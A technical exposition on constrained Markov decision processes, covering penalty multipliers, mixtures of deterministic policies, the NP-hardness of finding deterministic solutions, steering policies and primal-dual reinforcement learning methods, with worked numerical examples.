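The theorem also shows how to solve the constrained problem with methods for ordinary MDPs. One first solves the problem without a penalty. If the resulting policy is within budget, there is nothing more to do. Otherwise one looks for λ*, takes a policy selected just below it and another selected just above it, and mixes them. If their costs are c₊ (over budget) and c₋ (under budget), the probability of following the over-budget policy is

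w = (B − c₋) / (c₊ − c₋).

In the four-policy example, w = (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/3.

The usual way to find λ* is bisection. The cost of the selected policy never rises with λ, so one can start from an interval known to contain λ*, solve the MDP at its midpoint, keep the half in which the cost crosses the budget B, and repeat. The interval narrows, but usually no penalty selects a policy that has cost exactly B, so bisection does not find one.

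Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, use the straight pieces of the dual function to find λ* faster. Given one policy over budget and one under it, they try the penalty at which the two tie, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost. In the four-policy example, the search would start with (10, 9) and (0, 0), which tie at λ = 0.9. Both are worth 0 there, while (4, 6) is worth 2.4. Since (4, 6) is within budget, it replaces (0, 0). The new pair ties at λ = 3/6 = 0.5, where both are worth 4 and no policy is worth more, so the search ends at exactly λ*.

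Luo and Pappas apply this to a transmitter that keeps a remote receiver informed about two changing sources, each with three possible states. In every time slot the transmitter sends an update about one source or stays silent. The channel delivers 40% of updates, and a wrong estimate at the receiver costs 10 or 30 depending on the error. The aim is to minimize the average cost of errors while transmitting in at most 40% of slots. Here λ is a charge for each transmission:

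| Charge per transmission λ | Share of slots with a transmission |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.4 | 0.8185 |
| 3.4 to 5.2 | 0.6012 |
| 5.2 to 10 | 0.5758 |
| 10 to 13.4 | 0.3448 |
| 13.4 to 40 | 0.1724 |
| above 40 | 0 |

Even with no penalty on transmissions, the best policy doesn't transmit in 18% of slots, so a transmission frequency limit of 0.8185 or more has no effect. For a limit of 0.4, the critical multiplier λ* is 10, where the frequency drops from 0.5758 to 0.3448. The formula gives the policy that transmits more often a weight of (0.4 − 0.3448)/(0.5758 − 0.3448), or about 0.239. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 100 took 17 iterations to locate λ* to within 0.001, and the method of Luo and Pappas took four.

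One could avoid mixing by using only the under-budget policy, but Luo and Pappas warn that the two policies can behave quite differently. Compared with the mixture, the under-budget policy loses λ* for each unit of budget left unused, because λ* is the slope of the edge between the two policies. In the transmitter problem, this raises the average cost of errors by 10 × 0.0552, or about 0.55. In the four-policy example, it lowers the reward by 0.5 × 2 = 1, from 7 to 6.

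Garde, Champati and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Minimizing Age of Detection for a Markov Source over a Lossy Channel*, follow the same steps for a monitor that may request readings from a sensor in at most 10% of slots. They find λ* = 0.3, solve the penalized problem at 0.2999 and 0.3001, and obtain a randomization factor of 0.428. Changing the penalty by 0.0002 moves the request rate from one side of the limit to the other.

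### Mixing policies is not averaging their action probabilities

The formula for w is correct if the agent randomly picks one of the two policies at the start and keeps to it, because the expected cost is then the weighted average of the two policies' costs. The formula is generally wrong if the agent picks again at every step with the same weights.

We return to the machine that the agent can run or shut down for good, with a discount factor of 0.9. We call its two states left (on) and right (off), and the two choices on the left "stay" and "go". An agent that always chooses "stay" spends all of its discounted time on the left, and one that always chooses "go" spends 0.1 of it there.

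An even mixture of the two policies therefore spends 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of the time on the left. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at every step to choose which policy to follow, it is still on the left after t steps with probability 0.5ᵗ, so it spends 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, of the time there.

The two differ because the mixture uses a single draw, which links the choices at different steps. An agent that is still on the left after the first step must have drawn "stay", so it will remain there. Its probability of staying is one half at the first step and 1 afterwards. Averaged over the time spent on the left, this is 10/11, or about 0.909, which is the probability that the equivalent stationary policy uses at every step.

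*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) gives a formula for the reverse conversion, from a stationary policy that randomizes in one state to a mixture. Each action's weight in the mixture is proportional to its probability under the stationary policy divided by the share of time the agent would spend in that state if it always took that action there. For the policy that stays with probability 10/11, the ratios are (10/11)/1 for "stay" and (1/11)/0.1 for "go". These are equal, so the mixture is even. For the fair coin at each step, the ratios are 0.5/1 and 0.5/0.1, so "stay" gets a weight of only 1/11.

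Confusing the two can violate the constraint. Suppose the constraint limits time on the right to 0.45 of the total. The formula for w gives each policy a weight of one half, and a single draw with those weights meets the limit exactly. Drawing again at every step with the same weights puts the agent on the right for 0.82 of the time.

The recipe in *Constrained Markov Decision Process and Optimal Policies* (Huang and Zhang, 2012), a course report that goes through Beutler and Ross's proofs, has this problem. It finds the weight from the linear equation for a single draw, but then uses that weight in a stationary policy that randomizes at every step.

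Beutler and Ross do choose randomly between the two policies at every step, and they use continuity to show that a suitable probability exists. As the probability of following the over-budget policy at each step goes from 0 to 1, the expected cost changes continuously from below B to above it, so some probability gives exactly B. They don't compute this probability from a linear formula, which would assume that the long-run behavior of the combined policy is the average of the two. They call that assumption "tempting" but "erroneous".

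Their proof also requires both policies to take an action that is best for the penalized problem in every state, including states that the policy never visits. Suppose one policy always turns left at a junction and the other always turns right. The left-turning policy could prescribe a bad action on the right-hand road without losing reward, since it never goes there. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose which policy to follow may turn right and then take that action. This cannot happen if the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps to it.

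The distinction disappears if each run contains only one decision, as in the two-action problem. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) studies a learner that sees the conditions and then chooses one controller for each flight of a quadrotor, or for each episode of running a building. Each round, the learner uses bisection to find the smallest weight on cost that brings the estimated expected cost within budget. If the estimate jumps over the budget at that weight, the learner mixes the two neighboring distributions over controllers so that the estimated cost equals the budget. In the paper's experiments, total overruns were six to nine times lower than with methods that adjust the weight in response to past overruns, though this comparison tests the whole algorithm, not just the mixing step.

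### Coins, single draws and steering

For problems with many steps, the right bias for a coin tossed at every step can be hard to find. *Implementation Issues for Markov Decision Processes* describes the bias as the solution to a "(highly) nonlinear equation", which may not be available to someone who does not know all the model's parameters. *Estimation and Optimal Control for Constrained Markov Chains* (Ma, Makowski and Shwartz, 1986) uses queueing examples to show that implementing constrained optimal policies leads to several parameter estimation problems.

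With one budget, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, as Beutler and Ross reported in a note added in proof to their 1985 paper. Denardo and colleagues proved a matching result for mixtures under discounting, showing that the deterministic policies in the mixture can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. For a single budget, the agent can therefore store one deterministic policy and one alternative action.

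Drawing a policy once at the start avoids the nonlinear equation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) defines its policies this way. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) does the same for a problem in which a deterministic policy can have several separate groups of recurring states. There, the draw selects both a policy and a group. The agent steers the process into that group, which it can do from any starting state in this problem, and then follows the policy. The steps before arrival do not affect the long-run average.

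The disadvantage of a single draw is that no individual run has the average cost. If the four policies in the example were long-run policies with those costs and rewards per step, two runs in three would cost 4 per step forever and one in three would cost 10 per step.

Switching between the two policies during a run can bring each run's average close to the budget. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989), Ross proved that with one budget on a long-run average, a nonrandomized round-robin type of policy is optimal. In the example, such a policy could follow a timetable that uses (4, 6) two thirds of the time and (10, 9) the rest. Ross conjectured that a steering policy, which chooses between the two based on the entire past, is also optimal.

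In *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, Ma and Makowski study a policy that alternates between two stationary policies so that the average cost observed so far approaches a target. For example, the agent could follow (10, 9) while the running average is below 6 and (4, 6) while it is above. This requires no mixing weight, so the agent does not have to know the exact costs of the two policies. *Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026) uses such a steering algorithm for a sensor with a limit on its average transmission cost. At the end of each cycle, the algorithm chooses between a policy above the limit and one below it, according to the sampling rate so far.

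## What is lost by insisting on a deterministic policy (from 1989)

A steering algorithm makes no random choices, which is an advantage wherever people object to decisions made by chance. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees. Somebody has to answer for those decisions, reproduce them and explain them. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make a decision reproducible, but the only explanation for it is still that a number fell below a threshold. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are easier to predict and to coordinate. The objection has less force when the random choice is whether a transmitter sends an update, since nobody asks for that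 choice to be explained.

### How large the loss can be

With one budget, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state, but forbidding it there can lose almost all of the reward. If the budget in the two-action problem is 0.99, the best policy takes action 1 in 99% of cases and earns 0.99, while the only deterministic policy within budget earns 0. Across all policies, including those over budget, earnings range from 0 to 1, so refusing to randomize loses 99% of that range.

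*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the same point with its left/right example. When the process starts on the left with probability 0.51, rewards range from 0.49 to 1. Within the budget, the best randomized policy earns 0.98, while the best deterministic policy earns the minimum, 0.49. As the probability of starting on the left falls toward one half, the loss approaches its maximum, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

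The loss is usually smaller when a problem consists of many small decisions. Suppose an agent considers three items in turn and takes or leaves each one, with a total weight limit of 10.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

This is the standard knapsack problem. The best randomized policy always takes A and takes B with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 18.4. The best deterministic policy takes B and C, for a value of 15. Rounding the randomized policy down leaves only A, worth 12, so removing its randomness this way doesn't give the best deterministic policy. A fixed penalty doesn't produce that policy either, because it selects the items whose value per unit of weight is above λ and so never selects B and C without A.

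If there were hundreds of items, each small compared with the budget, the loss would hardly matter, because leaving out the one randomized item loses at most that item's value.

### Hamiltonian cycles

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem harder to solve. A linear program finds the best randomized policy efficiently, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, by showing that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case. This is the problem of deciding whether a route along the one-way edges of a network can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start. Nobody knows an efficient method for it.

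*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the construction, which is restated here in terms of cost. Each of the N vertices becomes a state, and each edge leaving a vertex becomes an action that moves the agent along that edge. The agent starts at a vertex s₀. Leaving s₀ costs 1, and every other move costs 0.

A deterministic policy always leaves a vertex by the same edge, so it either returns to s₀ every m steps or never returns. If it returns, its discounted cost is

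1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

It can't visit any other vertex twice on the way. If it did, it would go around the same loop forever and never get back to s₀. A policy that returns after exactly N steps has therefore visited every vertex once, and its route is a Hamiltonian cycle. For four vertices and a discount factor of 1/2, the possible costs are:

| Return to s₀ | Discounted cost |
|---|---|
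| every 2 steps | 4/3 |
| every 3 steps | 8/7 |
| every 4 steps (Hamiltonian cycle) | 16/15 |
| never | 1 |

Two budgets, one limiting the cost to at most 16/15 and the other limiting its negative to at most −16/15, together require the cost to be exactly 16/15. A deterministic policy that meets both budgets exists if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. An efficient method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem efficiently.

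With one budget, finding a feasible policy is easy because minimizing cost while ignoring reward is an ordinary MDP. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard. If we set the reward equal to the cost and keep only the upper limit of 16/15, every deterministic policy within budget earns either 1 or 16/15, and only a Hamiltonian cycle earns 16/15.

Randomizing removes the difficulty when the problem has a single discount factor. If one policy returns every three steps and another never returns, choosing the first with probability 7/15 gives an expected cost of exactly 16/15, whether or not the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Feinberg also proved that with several discount factors, finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomize.

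Accepting a nearly optimal deterministic policy doesn't remove the computational difficulty if the policy has to be stationary. With ten vertices and a discount factor of 0.9, a stationary deterministic policy within budget earns either about 1.54 or 1. If the discount factor is 1 − 1/N, the two possible rewards differ by at least 1/3 however large the network is. An efficient method that always came within 0.3 of the best stationary deterministic policy would therefore also be an efficient test for Hamiltonian cycles.

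### McMahan's approximation algorithms

McMahan avoids this obstacle by letting a deterministic policy use memory. The problem is still hard to solve exactly, because memory doesn't help in the knapsack example, where the history contains only the agent's own earlier choices, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard. But efficient methods can solve knapsack problems approximately, and McMahan extends these methods to MDPs with a fixed number of steps.

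The algorithm reverses the roles of reward and cost. For each reward v, it minimizes cost over the deterministic policies that earn at least v. The solution is the lowest-cost policy for the largest v that can be earned within the budget.

To do this, McMahan adds a "value demand" to the state, which is the expected reward that the agent must still earn. In state s with demand v, the agent chooses an action a and also a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state s′, such that

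r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

If the agent meets all the new demands, it has met the old one. The problem of choosing actions and demands to minimize cost is then an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice among four policies with (cost, reward) of (0, 0), (4, 6), (6, 6.5) and (10, 9), but first sees one of three equally likely signals that have no effect on anything. It wants to earn 7 on average. If it requires a reward of at least 7 after every signal, it must choose (10, 9) each time, at a cost of 10. It can also average 7 by requiring 9 after one signal and 6 after each of the other two, which lowers the average cost to (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6. This matches the best randomized policy for a budget of 6.

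An exact calculation would be slow because the number of ways to set the demands grows exponentially with the number of next states. The algorithm therefore sets them one state at a time and keeps a running total. It also rounds demands and totals down to multiples of a small unit, which limits the number of values it considers. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, so it never causes the policy to exceed the budget. It can reduce the reward, but the unit is small enough to keep this loss below a chosen ε.

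The running time is at most proportional to H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³, for H steps, S states, A actions and a largest reward of r, which is polynomial if rewards are not too large. A second version guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best reward when no reward is negative. Neither bound makes the method practical as it stands. For ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 2 × 10¹⁵. McMahan notes that rounding differences instead of sums would speed up the method.

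The method handles one constraint, which can limit the expected cost, the cost of every run, or the running total at every step of every run. It can't combine two of these limits or limit the probability of an overrun. It also aims only for the best deterministic policy, so it doesn't recover what the agent loses by not randomizing.

McMahan says the result for expected costs answers a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's proof. It does so for policies with memory. But Feinberg's deterministic policies are stationary, and the Hamiltonian cycle example rules out a similar approximation for them unless P = NP.

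A year later, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) replaced value demands with artificial budgets. In a state with budget b, the agent chooses an action and a budget for each next state, and the immediate cost plus the average of the new budgets must be at most b. Chong and colleagues had divided the limit in Haviv's example in much the same way, but in McMahan's method the agent chooses the division.

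Because this version rounds costs instead of rewards, its policy earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy within budget, but may exceed each budget by up to ε. Allowing these small overruns lets the method handle several budgets, constraints of different kinds and limits on the probability of an overrun. If rewards, costs and transitions are smooth enough, the method extends to continuous states, though the policy may then also lose up to ε of reward.

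The number of constraints has to stay small. Adding a second constraint raises the exponent of H in the running time from 7 to 13, and the exponent of 1/ε from 3 to 6. McMahan also proved that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds its budgets by no more than ε can be NP-hard.

McMahan tested this algorithm on knapsack problems against a textbook method and a faster version that used function approximation instead of tables. All three achieved high value. The textbook method always stayed within the weight limit, the new algorithm almost always did, and the function-approximation version had the worst overruns.

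### Using memory instead of chance

When rewards and costs are long-run averages and there is one budget, memory can replace randomization without any loss, as Ross's round-robin policies show. A fixed schedule can alternate between two policies and give each any desired share of the time, because no finite stretch of time affects a long-run average. Altman and Shwartz (1993), in *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains*, studied a broader class of alternating policies and showed that it contains an optimal policy for average-cost problems, and that this policy is easy to compute and carry out.

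Under discounting, the first few decisions carry a large share of the total weight, so a timetable may not be able to use the budget exactly. But it can if the agent faces the two-action problem at every step with a discount factor of 0.9 and a discounted budget of 3, which is 0.3 of the largest possible cost. If the agent takes action 1 whenever the remaining budget covers the discounted cost, it does so at steps 0, 1, 2, 12 and 47, and more and more rarely afterwards. The total cost approaches 3, so the agent loses nothing by not randomizing.

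If the discount factor is at least 1/2, this rule can exactly meet any budget between zero and the largest possible cost. With a factor of 0.4, the first step has 60% of the total weight and all later steps together have 40%, so no timetable can achieve a share between 40% and 60%.

Irreversible decisions can also prevent memory from recovering all of the loss from not randomizing. In the example of the machine that an agent can shut down permanently, the fuel budget is 5 and the best randomized policy earns 5. A deterministic policy without memory earns nothing within that budget. An agent that can count steps can run the machine for six steps and then shut it down, which earns about 4.69. A seventh step would exceed the budget by bringing the fuel used to 5.22.

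In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross conjectured that a steering policy is optimal. This policy requires little more storage than one deterministic policy. If the two policies it chooses between differ in a single state, the agent only has to store one extra action, the total cost so far and the number of steps.

Most of the conjecture follows from a tie between the two policies at the critical multiplier λ*. Suppose they have the same average penalized reward there and differ in one state. In a unichain MDP, the process keeps returning to some state under both policies, and the agent can choose to switch policies only in that state. Both policies have the same average penalized reward per step between returns, so the long-run average of r − λ*c doesn't depend on how the agent switches. If the average cost settles at B,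 the average reward must settle at the constrained optimum.

It remains to show that the average cost settles at B. Ma and Makowski (1999), in *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition*, proved that steering brings the average cost observed during a run to its target, under a condition on how the process returns to certain states. They had obtained such a result by 1988, and they listed the finite-state problems of Beutler and Ross among its applications. These results appear to prove Ross's conjecture for steering policies that switch when the process returns to a shared state, though nobody seems to have formally announced that the conjecture is settled.

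Steering avoids some of the objections to randomizing, because anyone with the record of past costs can reproduce a decision and see why the algorithm made it. But it still doesn't treat like cases alike. If the website used steering, two identical customers could see different pages because of what earlier customers had cost.

### When the state already supplies the randomness

In the example with three signals, the agent needed neither a coin nor a memory because it used the signal in place of a random draw. With more signals it could match other probabilities more closely, and with a continuous signal it could match any probability exactly. If the agent in the two-action problem first sees a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the deterministic rule "take action 1 if x is below 0.3" has the same expected reward and cost as the best randomized policy.

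Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, proved a general result of this kind. An MDP is atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action in any state. Their theorem for discounted problems also assumes that

- the starting distribution is fixed;
- there are finitely many rewards and costs, all of them bounded;
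- all of these share one discount factor below 1.

Under these conditions, every policy, including those that randomize and use memory, can be replaced by a stationary deterministic policy with exactly the same expected reward and costs. So if a constrained problem of this kind has an optimal policy, it has an optimal policy that is deterministic, however many budgets there are.

The result for one-step problems goes back to Dvoretzky and colleagues around 1950. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already shown that nonrandomized policies suffice in atomless problems with many steps if the policy can also depend on the step number. Removing that dependence was much harder. Part of the proof shows that a path connects any two deterministic policies, with expected reward and cost changing continuously along it. With a single criterion, every intermediate value must then occur on the path. Induction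 extends the argument to several criteria. A finite MDP has no such path, because the agent can only switch actions for a whole state at a time.

Many continuous control problems meet the atomless condition. For example, a robot whose position is affected by random disturbances has zero probability of reaching the exact same position twice. The state may also have discrete parts, such as whether a switch is on, as long as another part varies continuously and at random after every action. The condition fails for a simulator with no random disturbances, because the current state and action determine the next state exactly, and for a problem that always starts from the same position.

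Where the condition holds, the theorem offers some support for training a controller with random noise and then switching the noise off. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops such a method for constrained problems. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable deterministic policy exists, not that removing the noise will produce it. If a trained policy took action 1 with probability 0.3 and action 2 otherwise, whatever the value of x, then choosing the most likely action would mean always taking action 2. The policy in the theorem can also be a very irregular function of the state, which may be hard for a neural network to represent.

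The practical objections to randomization may also remain. Adding a fresh random number to the state at every step makes a finite MDP atomless. The policy is then formally deterministic, but a customer whose treatment depends on that number has the same reason to complain as under a randomized policy.

Even when a deterministic policy is optimal, a fixed penalty may not find it. If x affects neither reward nor cost, the penalty makes action 1 better for every x, worse for every x, or tied for every x. A fixed penalty can work if x affects the reward. Suppose action 1 has reward x instead of 1, and still costs 1. With a penalty of 0.7, action 1 is better exactly when x is above 0.7, which happens 30% of the time and uses the whole budget of 0.3.

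## Learned penalty weights and mixtures of trained policies (2018 and 2019)

The penalty of 0.7 works in the last example only because whoever sets it knows the distribution of x. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error, nobody knows the right penalty in advance. The common practice was to guess a penalty, train a policy, look at how it behaved, and guess again.

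In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested how well a search over fixed penalty weights works as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new policy for every combination. With the marker alone, all seven policies met the requirement and many also did well at the task. With the lava added, only two of 49 policies met both requirements and did well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did. A grid can miss a good combination that lies between its points, but this search had already taken 343 training runs without finding one.

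### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, made the penalty part of what the algorithm learns. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy, each round of training makes two changes:

θ ← θ + η₂ × (gradient of V_r(π) − λV_c(π) with respect to θ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ (V_c(π) − B)).

A primal-dual method alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. It updates the policy by ordinary training on the reward r − λc, and it raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers λ when the policy is under. Such methods for constrained MDPs go back at least to Borkar's 2005 work.

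The step sizes η₁ and η₂ shrink during training. Each must have an infinite sum, so that the updates can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that noise averages out. The ratio η₁/η₂ must also go to zero. For example, η₁ = 1/k and η₂ = 1/k^0.6 in round k meet these conditions. The policy then changes much faster than the multiplier, so it trains against an almost constant penalty, and each multiplier update is based on a policy that has almost finished adapting.

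A third component, the critic, changes faster still. It is a network that predicts the discounted total to come from each state. A critic can learn step by step only if its target can be written as a discounted sum over steps, and not every constraint has that form. The algorithm therefore trains the policy and critic on a discounted version of the penalized reward, but updates λ using the actual constraint, measured over whole episodes.

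Tessler and colleagues claim that training converges, with probability one, to a fixed point, and that this point is within budget if every local minimum of expected cost is within budget. The penalty weight λ keeps growing while the policy is over budget, so cost eventually dominates the training signal and the policy moves toward a local minimum of cost. The version with a critic needs the same assumption about the discounted cost. Neither result guarantees that the final policy earns the most reward possible within the budget.

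Even the claim of convergence is doubtful when the optimal policy must be randomized. The proof assumes that the policy settles at θ(λ) for each λ, then analyzes the updates to λ as if θ(λ) changed gradually. In the two-action problem, θ(λ) jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1. Both updates are at rest only at the constrained optimum, p = 0.3 and λ = 1, but the proof does not show that training reaches it.

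The paper also remarks that the solution of the penalized problem approaches that of the constrained problem as λ increases. This can hold if the penalty applies only to cost above the budget. But the Lagrangian also rewards the agent for every unit of cost it saves below the budget, so a large λ drives cost to its minimum. The algorithm does not depend on the remark, because it lowers λ again once the policy is under budget.

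For their main experiment, Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average torque below 25%, which would prolong the life of the motors. They compared the learned multiplier with four fixed penalties, using a million steps of training for each run. Each cell gives the average torque and then the reward:

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ |
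|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364 | 28.4%, 3199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2611 | 31.4%, 1768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2990 | 40.8%, 2462 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1547 |
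| Ant | 36.7%, 1313 | 35.9%, 1234 | 16.6%, 1012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1032 |

HalfCheetah provides the strongest evidence for learning the penalty. One fixed penalty let the robot use far too much torque, the next larger one tested left it with no reward, and the learned multiplier ended in between. But those two fixed penalties differ by a factor of 10,000, so a finer search might have found a good one. Torque is also continuous, so the boundary of achievable cost and reward may be curved, in which case a fixed penalty can select points along it. The experiment shows that learning λ avoids a search over fixed penalties, but it doesn't test whether any fixed penalty could have worked.

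The learned policies were slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. On Walker2d, the policy trained with no penalty was already within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as the learned one. A higher penalty sometimes led to more torque, as on Swimmer when λ rose from 0 to 0.00001. Beutler and Ross showed that this cannot happen with policies that are exactly optimal for their penalties, so some of the differences in the table must come from imperfect training.

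The update is still in use. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) modifies the version in OmniSafe, a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning. That version also moves the multiplier by a gradient step and clips it at zero, but Adam, a standard optimizer, sets the step size. Adam's first step is the same size for a small overrun as for a large one. Tessler and colleagues slowly reduced their step size to avoid oscillation, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce oscillation further with methods from control engineering.

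### Whether the two problems share their solutions

A proposition in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) suggests that if the multiplier settled at the right value, training against it would give the right policy. The proposition assumes a convex set of policies, at least one policy strictly under budget, and a budget that lowers the best achievable reward. It states that for every λ > 0 there is a budget, and for every budget a λ, such that the penalized and constrained problems "share the same optimal solutions".

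The first half of the proof in their appendix starts from a policy π that is optimal for some λ and sets the budget to V_c(π). If another policy within that budget earned more reward, its penalized reward would also be higher than π's, because its cost would be no higher. This contradicts the optimality of π for λ, so π solves the constrained problem.

This half of the proposition is of little use in the two-action problem. A penalty of 0.5 selects p = 1 and gives a budget of 1, which excludes no policy. A penalty of 2 selects p = 0 and gives a budget of 0, which no policy can go below. Neither budget satisfies the proposition's assumptions. For every budget strictly between 0 and 1, the only candidate penalty is λ = 1.

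The second half of the proof starts from a budget and its optimal policy π\*. Because there is no duality gap, π\* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\*, so it is an optimal solution of the penalized problem. The proof then treats it as "the optimal solution", which requires the optimum to be unique. In the two-action problem, p = 1 also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ\* but violates the budget.

The proposition is correct if it means only that every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalized one. The stronger claim, that the two problems have the same solutions, holds when the penalized optimum is unique, as in one of the paper's examples, a penalty that favors more random policies. For an ordinary budget on expected cost, the stronger claim fails whenever the optimum has to mix two policies.

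The algorithm in the same paper doesn't depend on the proposition. It computes a best policy for the average multiplier only to check how close it is to the optimum. It returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds of training.

### A mixture from repeated play

Le and colleagues obtain this mixture by treating the constrained problem as a game between an online learning algorithm, which sets λ, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which chooses a policy. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) use the same approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, taking it from Freund and Schapire's work on repeated games. In each round, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that maximizes r − λc, and the online algorithm then adjusts λ according to how far that policy is over or under budget. After T rounds, the output is a mixture policy that draws one of the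 T policies uniformly at random.

This can be done by hand for the two-action problem. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes by the full overrun in each round, and the learner chooses action 2 if there is a tie.

| Round | λ | Best action | Cost minus budget | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.50 |
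| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 2 (tie) | −0.3 | 0.36 |

In round 12, λ is back at 0.7 and rounds 2 to 11 repeat. Three of the ten policies in each cycle take action 1, so the mixture approaches p = 0.3, although every policy in it is deterministic. After 101 rounds, the mixture takes action 1 with probability 0.307.

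The multiplier λ starts at 0 and rises or falls by the overrun in each round, so after T rounds it equals T times the average overrun. Since λ never goes above 1.6 here, the average overrun is at most 1.6/T.

### Why the error is at most the average regret

The general argument measures how well the online algorithm has chosen its multipliers. Let L(π, λ) be the Lagrangian, and suppose λ has to lie between 0 and a cap M. The algorithm that sets λ tries to make L small. Its regret after T rounds is

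R = Σ L(πₜ, λₜ) − min over λ of Σ L(πₜ, λ),

which compares the multipliers it used with the best single multiplier in hindsight. For a "no-regret" algorithm, R grows more slowly than T, so the average regret δ = R/T goes to zero. One such algorithm is online gradient descent, which is the multiplier update of Tessler and colleagues with a cap. With a suitable step size, its regret is at most M × G × √T, where G is the largest possible difference between cost and budget.

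Let π̄ be the mixture and λ̄ the average multiplier. The expected reward and cost of π̄ are the averages over the T policies, so for every λ between 0 and M,

L(π̄, λ) = (1/T) Σ L(πₜ, λ) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(πₜ, λₜ) − δ.

The inequality is just the definition of regret. Each πₜ is a best policy for λₜ, so replacing it with the constrained optimum π\* cannot increase the sum:

(1/T) Σ L(πₜ, λₜ) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(π\*, λₜ) = L(π\*, λ̄) ≥ V_r(π\*).

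The last step holds because π\* is within budget, so its penalty term cannot lower the Lagrangian below its reward. Putting the two lines together gives

V_r(π̄) − λ (V_c(π̄) − B) ≥ V_r(π\*) − δ for every λ from 0 to M.

Setting λ = 0 shows that the mixture's reward is at most δ below the optimum. Setting λ = M shows that a large overrun would require a large gain in reward. But by duality, a policy that exceeds the budget by some amount can earn at most λ\* times that amount more than π\*, so the overrun is at most δ/(M − λ\*). If the cap M is at least λ\* + 1, neither the loss of reward nor the overrun exceeds the average regret δ.

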